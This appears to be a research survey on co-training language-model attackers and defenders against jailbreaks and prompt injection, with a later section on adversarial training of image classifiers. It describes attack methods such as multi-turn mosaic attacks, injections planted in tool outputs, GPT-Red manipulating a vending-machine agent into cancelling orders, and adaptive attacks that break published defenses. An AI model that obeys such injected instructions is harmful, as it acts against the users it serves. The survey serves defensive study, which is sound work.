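Paulus and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is unique because the defender's best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. If so, an equilibrium defender wouldn't need a minimax guarantee, because it would respond optimally to every prompt, as in MAGIC's theorem. But the best reply they describe depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, and the defender is given neither.

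Suppose half of the original requests are harmful, and the attacker turns 30% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones into the same prompt. When the defender sees this prompt, the original request is harmful 75% of the time, so the defender should deflect. If the attacker reversed the two percentages, the defender should answer, so its best reply depends on the attacker. A perfect check that rewrites preserve meaning might rule this out, but people ask the same question for good and bad reasons.

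A score that is nearly zero-sum keeps some of the guarantee. *Reflections and Fragments* splits the attacker's score $J_A$ and the defender's score $J_D$ into a part on which they are opposed and a part they share:

$$U=\tfrac12(J_A-J_D),\qquad C=\tfrac12(J_A+J_D),$$

so that $J_A=U+C$ and $J_D=-U+C$. If $C$ varies by at most $\Delta$, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the actual game allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon+\Delta$ in the zero-sum game with payoffs $U$ and $-U$.

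For malicious conversations in the paper's experiments, $C$ ranges from −0.50, when the attacker never poses a real threat, to 0.10, when it partly succeeds. $\Delta$ is therefore 0.60, although the paper gives 0.50. This is a lot of slack, since the part of the score that tracks progress toward harm can change $U$ by at most 1.5.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Self-RedTeam scores one prompt and one reply at a time. In what La Malfa and colleagues call a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a harmful aim across several requests that are each harmless on their own. A defender can therefore get a perfect score on every turn and still help cause harm.

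Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a defender that sees only the current prompt. Suppose that answering a certain request is useful in one conversation but completes something harmful in another. The defender can't tell the two conversations apart, so it answers with the same probability $p$ in both. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least $p$. Perfect safety requires $p=0$, which means the harmless user never gets an answer.

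Looking back over a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem, since the prompt that reveals the attacker's aim may have come earlier. Most chat models read the whole conversation, up to some limit, but they usually don't have access to the same person's other conversations, so an attacker can spread the requests over several.

Theorem 5.1 shows that the defender has enough memory if it keeps what La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman, a running summary of the conversation that the system updates after every turn. The summary must always contain enough information to determine whether answering now could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. If it could, the defender refuses; otherwise, it replies helpfully.

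In any finished conversation, only refusals follow the last request that the defender answered. The watchman had verified that answering that request could not lead to harm if only refusals followed, so the conversation is safe. If the defender answered nothing, the conversation is safe by assumption.

Helpfulness needs stronger assumptions. The theorem assumes that whenever a harmless user needs an answer, giving it is safe given the conversation so far. This excludes the hardest cases, in which a researcher and a criminal have exactly the same conversation, so no memory of it could tell them apart. The theorem also assumes that, for each summary and prompt, a single reply is useful in every harmless conversation that leads to them.

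The watchman's memory can be small. If harm requires 20 particular pieces, the watchman may need to distinguish $2^{20}$ situations, about a million, but it can record which one it is in with 20 bits, one for each piece. Recognizing the pieces is harder, and proving that a watchman never misses a dangerous combination can take exponentially many checks.

An imperfect watchman gives a weaker guarantee. If it misses each dangerous situation with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of harm over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$, so with a miss rate of 0.1%, the risk in a 50-turn conversation is at most 5%. But $\delta$ is the miss rate in the worst situation, not the average over test cases. A watchman that always gives the same verdict in the same situation has a worst-case miss rate of either 0 or 1. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a watchman can have an arbitrarily small average error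 and still fail every time against an attacker who aims for the situation it misses.

In the experiments, attackers and defenders trained against each other in multi-turn conversations, without a watchman. The experiments used three open models: Qwen3.6 35B, Gemma 4 26B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each role had its own small set of weights added to the frozen model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that the defender refused, averaged over three saved versions of each trained model.

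| Model and test set | Attack success, neither side trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Harmless requests refused, untrained | Harmless requests refused, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildMosaic | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 22.4 | 26.4 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma, WildMosaic | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
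| Gemma, AdvBench | 69.9 | 80.3 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek, WildMosaic | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, AdvBench | 6.0 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek, WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 | not reported | not reported |

Training lowered attack success in every row, but nearly half of the attacks on Gemma still succeeded on WildMosaic, the paper's own collection of prompts. Most of the results for DeepSeek were not statistically significant.

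Some of the improvement may come simply from refusing more often. On WildJailbreak, Gemma refused about 10.5 percentage points more harmless requests after training. Refusing that many more conversations at random would have lowered attack success from 42.1% to about 37.7%, three quarters of the actual drop. Qwen clearly learned more than indiscriminate refusal. On AdvBench, extra refusals at random would have lowered its attack success only to about 21%, but it fell to 7.1%.

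The paper's main text presents AdvBench as unfamiliar material, but 475 of its 520 goals were in the training set, according to the appendix, so WildJailbreak is the better test of new goals. Judge error is a concern here too, because Qwen and Gemma each had another copy of the same frozen model as judge, which may well share the defender's blind spots. DeepSeek was too unreliable to judge itself, so Qwen judged it instead.

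The table's figures for trained defenders also come from attacks by the untrained model. In a separate test on Qwen with 1,040 goals, untrained attackers succeeded 8.2% of the time against the trained defender, and the attacker from the defender's own training succeeded 10.9%.

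## How well do co-trained language models resist new attackers?

For a co-trained language model, an attack from outside its training game is the equivalent of the new attacks on KataGo. Such outside attacks almost always succeed less often after co-training than before, but they still often succeed against small open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is far more robust, but most of the published evidence on it comes from tests with the attacker that supplied its training data.

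### Small open models

Self-RedTeam's defender finished training with nearly 100% of its replies judged harmless. Liu and colleagues then attacked it with three automated methods that were not used in training. PAIR uses another language model to revise a prompt based on the defender's replies, AutoDAN searches for prompts by optimization, and X-Teaming plans whole conversations. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three sizes of Qwen2.5.

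| Model | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 88.0 | 62.0 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| 7 billion | 88.0 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 18.5 | 55.5 | 33.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 66.0 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 10.5 |

Training lowered these figures by 31% on average, but X-Teaming still succeeded two thirds of the time against the largest model. The near-perfect training score did not predict this weakness. A comparison model trained on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker, also quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness but then did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

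X-Teaming attacks through conversations that go beyond Self-RedTeam's single prompt and reply. For the two larger models, training helped least against X-Teaming. All six X-Teaming figures are even whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 50 goals. If so, the drop from 76% to 66% is only five goals, which could be chance. The smallest model's drop from 88% to 62% is too large to be chance.

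Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC, and Paulus and colleagues ran similar tests of AdvGame. Both included the published Self-RedTeam model for comparison. They also used TAP, which is related to PAIR but follows several lines of revision at once; AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method related to AutoDAN; and GCG, which uses the defender's weights to compute strings that are mostly unreadable. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B. Its last column gives the results for the defender from the system named in the first column.

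| Tested for | Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | System's own defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| MAGIC | TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| MAGIC | GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| MAGIC | AutoDAN | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| MAGIC | AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| MAGIC | X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| AdvGame | PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| AdvGame | TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
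| AdvGame | GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame | AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

Every outside method had a higher success rate than the 9% of MAGIC's own attacker, and AutoDAN-Turbo's was six times as high. A developer can learn very little about the worst case from the GCG result, because GCG succeeded less often than plain requests with no disguise, which worked 13.4% of the time in the same test.

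By contrast, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests when given ten tries at each, slightly more than PAIR or TAP. Only GCG did clearly better, at 25.3%, using the kind of unreadable text that the game leaves out. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with 9.1% for PAIR, 12.8% for TAP and 24.4% for GCG.

Llama's improvement probably comes partly from refusing more requests. The share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Qwen's share fell only from 100% to 94.4%, so most of its gain from AdvGame must come from something else.

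The two tables aren't comparable. All three teams tested a Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B with PAIR. Liu and colleagues found that the training cut attack success by 39%, while Wen and colleagues found 28% and Paulus and colleagues found 17%. The teams used different judges and settings, and each had reason to want its own method to look good. In all three studies, Self-RedTeam reduced the success of every outside attack tested.

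### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

These experiments were all small. Self-RedTeam's training runs typically took two to four hours on four processors, and AdvGame's took at most two days on sixteen. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They describe this as the largest published training run devoted to safety.

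GPT-Red mainly attempts prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but less.

The threat model, which defines what the attacker may do and what information it gets, is fairly strict. For indirect injections, GPT-Red may change one tool response or a small set of unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to replace. It gets a limited number of trial attacks on the defender, but sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, along with the probabilities of the words the defender chose. Programs and language models check each final attack, and an attack that breaks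 the rules gets no reward.

Each training game starts from an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The system picks a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red submits an attack, the defender carries on with its task, and both models learn from the outcome. The defender earns rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing the task. The two models' rewards are generally not exact opposites, so the game isn't zero-sum and a minimax guarantee wouldn't cover it even at equilibrium.

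In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on one narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including some that were robust in different ways. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses.

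They also checked whether the two sides were improving or just cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. With cycling, late versions of the attacker would have lost the ability to beat some earlier defenders, but later versions did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. This is good evidence that the attacker improved, though only against defenders from the same run.

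GPT-Red was a strong attacker outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues report in OpenAI's announcement that it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. The defender was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

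### What the tests of GPT-5.6 measure

GPT-5.6 was not one of the players in this game. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first and then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Whatever point the self-play reached, then, GPT-5.6 isn't half of an equilibrium pair, and its robustness has to be judged by tests alone. The main results are these:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
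|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mostly GPT-Red, saved in advance | Defended in just over 50% to 89% of cases |
| Held-out indirect injection exercise | GPT-Red, adapting to each model | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks from the public competition | People, replayed | None succeeded |

The scenarios in the injection exercise were new to GPT-5.6, but the model had trained on attacks written by the same attacker. The attack success rate fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 on, which shows that OpenAI's models have become much better at resisting GPT-Red and its predecessors. The exercise left out the safeguards OpenAI's products add around the model, so it probably overstates how often the same attacks would work in practice.

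The lowest defense rates come from a deliberately hard test. Wallace and colleagues ranked saved attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and all tasks in which an agent writes code. On the hardest of these sets, nearly half the cases were graded as failures, though a few of those may be grading errors because some test cases are ambiguous or mislabeled. These figures matter more for security than an average over all of GPT-Red's attacks, because a real attacker would pick strong attacks over average ones.

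The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, and resisting all of them is an achievement. (The grader marked one as successful, but human reviewers found that it had failed.) However, the participants had written them for earlier models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. Tensor Trust, an outside collection of direct attacks on which GPT-5.6 also improved, has the same limitation. As with the old KataGo attacker, replaying old attacks doesn't show how well an attacker that adapts would do.

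The most informative test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed defender became better than self-play attackers at beating that defender, but worse at beating others. This suggests that the new attacker would have a higher success rate than GPT-Red. GPT-Red is a generalist, so its result of under 4% probably isn't the best that an attacker of its size could do.

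Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. The threat model leaves out other attacks, such as those by an attacker who controls two web pages that the agent reads one after the other. Separately, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and outside testers looked for gaps in the safeguards of GPT-5.6.

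The models don't seem to gain robustness by becoming less useful. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected, and Wallace and colleagues tested specifically for refusals of legitimate requests.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests of the small models used standard attack methods, and Paulus and colleagues ran theirs with default settings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests make a defense look much better than it is. They took 12 published defenses, chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each one, and gave each attack a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

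Attack success rates often rose sharply when the attacks were adaptive. Standard attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The most resistant of four attack detectors still let 71% of attacks through. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares the results, failed 76% of the time even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

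Human attackers did even better. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. Counting a success by any participant favors the human group, but a deployed model also faces many attackers at once.

None of the 12 defenses trained against a learned attacker the way Self-RedTeam or AdvGame did, so the study doesn't show that co-training fails. The nearest case is Data Sentinel, a detector fine-tuned on a minimax objective. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to get past the detector in every case. Training on a minimax objective evidently doesn't protect a defense if the training attacks are too weak or too narrow.

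Their explanation for the failures favors co-training. Several of the defenses were trained on attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on images, only training that kept searching for new attacks against the current model produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. By that reasoning, GPT-5.6 should do much better than these 12 defenses against single prompt injections, but there is less reason to expect it to do well against other kinds of attack. Nasr also worked on GPT-Red.

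The public competition that supplied the human attacks on GPT-5.6 gives an idea of what new attackers can do to leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

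Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received nearly 21,000 attempts each on average, so even a 0.5% rate would mean about 100 successful attacks.

The number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates before counting, so if each model had had only a few weaknesses, participants would have run out of new ways to exploit them. There was no sign of this within the three weeks. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the exact action they had to trigger and the conversation so far, but they had only one turn to trigger it.

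Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model trained with an older kind of adversarial training, which uses attacks from people, prompted models and real use. Opus 4.5 had the best result in the competition, and if Anthropic trained it in a similar way, it was not co-trained with a learned attacker. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which would show how well co-trained models resist people who can adapt to them.

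### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a model much less if the attacker can try again, as in the earlier example of an attacker who starts a hundred conversations. If each of $n$ independent tries succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table applies this same formula to three of the rates above: the upper limit for GPT-5.6 in the injection exercise, Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, and GPT-5.6's rate on GPT-Red's direct injections.

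| Success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 99.97% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

Real tries aren't independent. Suppose a model always fails in 4% of scenarios and never in the others. The attacker's average success rate is again 4%, but 50 tries at one scenario succeed no more often than a single try. If an attacker doesn't learn from failures, its success rate over many tries lies between this case and the independent one, so the table gives the highest rate it could expect for a given average. An attacker that does learn can exceed the rate in the table.

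Anthropic tested repeated prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must be much harder to attack in some scenarios than in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

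MAGIC's X-Teaming test shows the same pattern. The test tries ten different attack strategies on each harmful goal and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. MAGIC cut the success rate of individual prompts from 50.7% to 43.0%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed for 99.6% of goals, but the actual figure was 85.4%. Wen and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam barely changed the success rate of individual prompts, which was 50.4%.

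The tests also define an attempt differently. In the GPT-5.6 exercise, GPT-Red could run trial attacks on the defender before submitting, so one attempt may represent many interactions, while an attempt in the competition was a single exchange. This makes GPT-5.6's result more impressive than it looks when only the raw percentages are compared.

Later models have done better in some areas. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive injections against the model in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. However, Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable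 replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. All of these models now have successors.

### Does it help to train the attacker?

Training on a good, fixed set of attacks might improve a defender just as much, and it is simpler and takes less compute. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each tested this by training a second defender without a learning attacker. The table shows how often disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, succeeded against each version.

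| System | Attacker absent or fixed | Attacker trained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion parameters | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| AdvGame, 7 billion | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| MAGIC, 7 billion | 12.7 | 19.8 |

Self-RedTeam's advantage varies by test set. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against the defender trained without an attacker and 6.4% of the time against the one trained with an attacker. On another set of jailbreaks, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The defender trained without an attacker also apparently saw only plain requests in training, so it may have done worse because it saw no disguised prompts, which need not come from a learning attacker.

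AdvGame isolates the second factor better. There, the fixed attacker still rewrote prompts but learned only to produce the right format. Training it properly halved attack success on WildJailbreak and reduced it from 15.0% to 10.3% on the other jailbreak set, but hardly changed it on HarmBench. Other design choices had larger effects. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one by one instead of comparing them in pairs, and to 49.5% without the moving average of the weights.

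In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues found that the defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted harmful prompts better than the fully co-trained one, but was less useful and more cautious in general. It answered 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5% for the co-trained defender, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.5%, compared with 33.2%.

Wallace and colleagues found a clear benefit from self-play at OpenAI's scale. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could run trial attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct prompt injections. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of self-play, because most of the benchmarks consist of attacks by trained attackers, which are probably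 closer to what that defender saw in training than to what the others saw.

There is also some evidence for why a learning attacker might help. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. The defender in self-play therefore practiced on a wider range of attacks, as Jaques had argued.

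Co-training has made all of these models harder to attack. In tests of the three small systems, it reduced the success of outside single-prompt attacks by 11% to 84%, and the success of X-Teaming's conversations by 5% to 30%. Its advantage over training with a fixed attacker is smaller and less consistent, and for MAGIC that advantage is fewer needless refusals. For GPT-5.6, the gain against GPT-Red's own attacks is very large. It is much harder to say how much of that gain would survive against an attacker trained specifically to beat GPT-5.6, and what happened with KataGo is a reason not to assume that most of it would.

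## What has adversarial training shown for image classifiers?

Researchers have used minimax training on image classifiers for much longer than on language models, and they can state exactly which changes the attacker may make to an image. In a typical test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the attacker may shift each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under attack. Because the allowed changes are simply defined, researchers can also try to prove that none of them makes the classifier mislabel an image.

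### Gradient steps and the inner maximum

With projected gradient descent, Mądry and colleagues search for the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, by repeating the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)\right),$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction in which each color value should move, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back into the allowed set. Their best classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46%.

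The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If the inner maximum is below $\log 2\approx0.693$, the correct label gets more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no allowed change causes a misclassification. An upper bound of 0.3 on the inner maximum would therefore be a certificate, but gradient steps give only a lower bound. If they stop at a loss of 0.3, the true maximum could be 0.3 or something much larger, such as 5.

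Restarting from random points does little to close this gap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If the harmful changes formed a box spanning 90% of the allowed range for each value, the box would make up only $0.9^{3072}\approx3\times10^{-141}$ of the allowed set, so the attack would find it only if the gradient led there. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), one classifier kept 83.1% accuracy against 100,000 random changes per image, but 52.1% against 100 gradient steps. So for at least 31% of the images, a harmful change existed that all the random changes missed.

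Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than their own attack did. They compared this to cryptography, where security proofs assume an attacker with limited computing power. This kind of guarantee is reasonable to aim for, but their support for it was experimental.

The loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) expresses the underlying zero-sum game in terms of classification errors, which have no useful gradient. The change that produces the highest loss doesn't always cause an error. For example, if the correct label gets 45% and two rivals get 27.5% each, the loss is 0.80 and the classifier is right. If the correct label gets 49% and one rival gets 51%, the loss is only 0.71, but the classifier is wrong.

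### Misleading gradients

Some defenses looked robust because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, the earlier two-pixel classifier answers "cat" whenever $2x_1-x_2$ is above zero. If it first rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, few of its answers change, but its score now changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Moving the image from $(0.6,\,0.3)$ to $(0.2,\,0.7)$ still fools the classifier, but an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point, so testing with that attack reveals no weakness.

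Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this kind of problem in seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. They developed a way around each form of it:

- If a step such as rounding has no useful slope, the attack runs the classifier as it is but computes the gradient as though that step did nothing. In the example, the slopes become 2 and −1, which lead straight to $(0.2,\,0.7)$.
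- If the defense is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attack searches over a different set of variables that avoids the chain.

With these methods they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two remaining defenses both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept an accuracy of 47%, about what they had reported.

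Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a misleading gradient. For example, an attacker allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. Another sign is that random search finds harmful changes that gradient steps miss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The cross-entropy loss can cause the same problem by accident. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct label 2 points above the wrong one, which then has a probability of 12%. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces that probability to about $10^{-87}$. The gradient is proportional to this probability and rounds to exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

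*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced hand-tuned tests with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth searches at random, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

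Of 49 published classifiers without randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. One classifier kept 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the version with the other loss. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the most robust classifiers all used variations of their training method.

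*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and is open to submissions of stronger attacks. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024. The best CIFAR-10 entry in that copy had 71.07% accuracy under attack and 93.27% on unaltered images, and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The record may have risen since, but 71.07% is already a large improvement on 44%.

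### Attackers that are networks

A developer can train a network to produce attacks instead of running a new search for each image. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) trained classifiers against such networks. This restricts the inner maximum to changes that a network of fixed design can produce. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the attacker's information matters. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step gradient attack.

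| Attacker used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| Network that sees only the image | 94.53 | 0.01 |
| Network that also sees the gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 |
| The same kind of network, applied twice | 85.35 | 54.32 |

The second row gives serious reason for caution about co-training in general. The attacker was a network trained with a reward for raising the classifier's loss, yet the resulting classifier had essentially no robustness. The gradient shows where the current classifier is weak, and an attacker without it apparently produced changes that were too easy to resist.

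A learned attacker that was given the gradient produced a more accurate classifier than the hand-written attack, projected gradient descent. It was also faster. A pass through the training data took 805 seconds with the two-step network and 1,311 with projected gradient descent. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from other differences, because Jiang and colleagues copied the 47.04% for the projected gradient descent classifier from the original paper instead of retraining it. They also tested before AutoAttack existed.

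*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the network choose only the settings of projected gradient descent for each image: the largest change allowed, the step size and the number of steps. Early in training the network allowed changes of many sizes, and later mostly large ones. Training this way raised the robust accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier under AutoAttack from 51.69% to 53.58%, and that of a stronger method from 53.90% to 55.52%. With a much larger classifier, the gain over the best earlier method was only 0.4 points.

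The attack network in LAS-AT is rewarded for raising the classifier's loss, but also when training on its altered images makes the classifier more robust to a second, standard attack, and when accuracy on unaltered images stays high. The game is therefore not zero-sum in practice. In a test on a smaller classifier, rewarding only the loss gave 49.06% robust accuracy, and adding the other two rewards gave 49.89%. Jia and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the attack network's weights. Even then, it guarantees only a point where the classifier's slope is close to zero, up to an error that depends on how well the attacker does.

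*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) uses the equilibrium to build a better attack. A generator network learns to alter images while a stand-in classifier learns to resist it. At equilibrium, the generator's attack secures at least the value of the game against every classifier of the same type as the stand-in, so it should work on a target the attacker has never queried. The minimax guarantee also applies to the defender, but it covers only changes the generator can produce.

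### Equilibria for classifiers

As in the inspection game, a defender can gain by randomizing. Suppose one classifier mislabels a cat when the attacker brightens the photograph, and another does so when the attacker darkens it. A defender who picks between them at random for each query loses only half the time.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker has a single value if both players may randomize, so there are always pairs of policies arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The paper also gives algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that approximately achieves this value.

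A finite version of the game is easier to solve. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) tabulates how known attacks and defenses score against each other and finds the equilibrium by linear programming. The guarantee covers only the attacks in that table. Randomizing a defense also doesn't protect it from a better test. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine randomized defenses and found that accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for seven of them.

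Even if a robust equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. In 2023, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier when attacker and defender take turns playing best responses. For example, suppose a weak feature of the image is $0.1$ for cats and $-0.1$ for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by up to $0.3$. The classifier gives the feature a weight between −1 and 1, and its payoff is the weight times the feature, with the sign reversed for dogs.

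1. The classifier starts with a weight of 1.
2. The attacker shifts the feature by $0.3$ against it, so cats now have $-0.2$ and dogs $0.2$.
3. The classifier's best response is to switch its weight to −1.
4. The attacker shifts the feature the other way, so cats have $0.4$ and dogs $-0.4$.
5. The classifier switches back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

At equilibrium, the classifier gives the feature a weight of 0, and the attacker shifts the feature by exactly $0.1$ so that it carries no information. If the classifier also had a reliable feature, it would rely on that one alone. Jiang and colleagues describe a related cycle in which the attacker's search is inexact. Training on a poorly chosen change can then push the classifier's weights in the opposite direction from training on the worst change.

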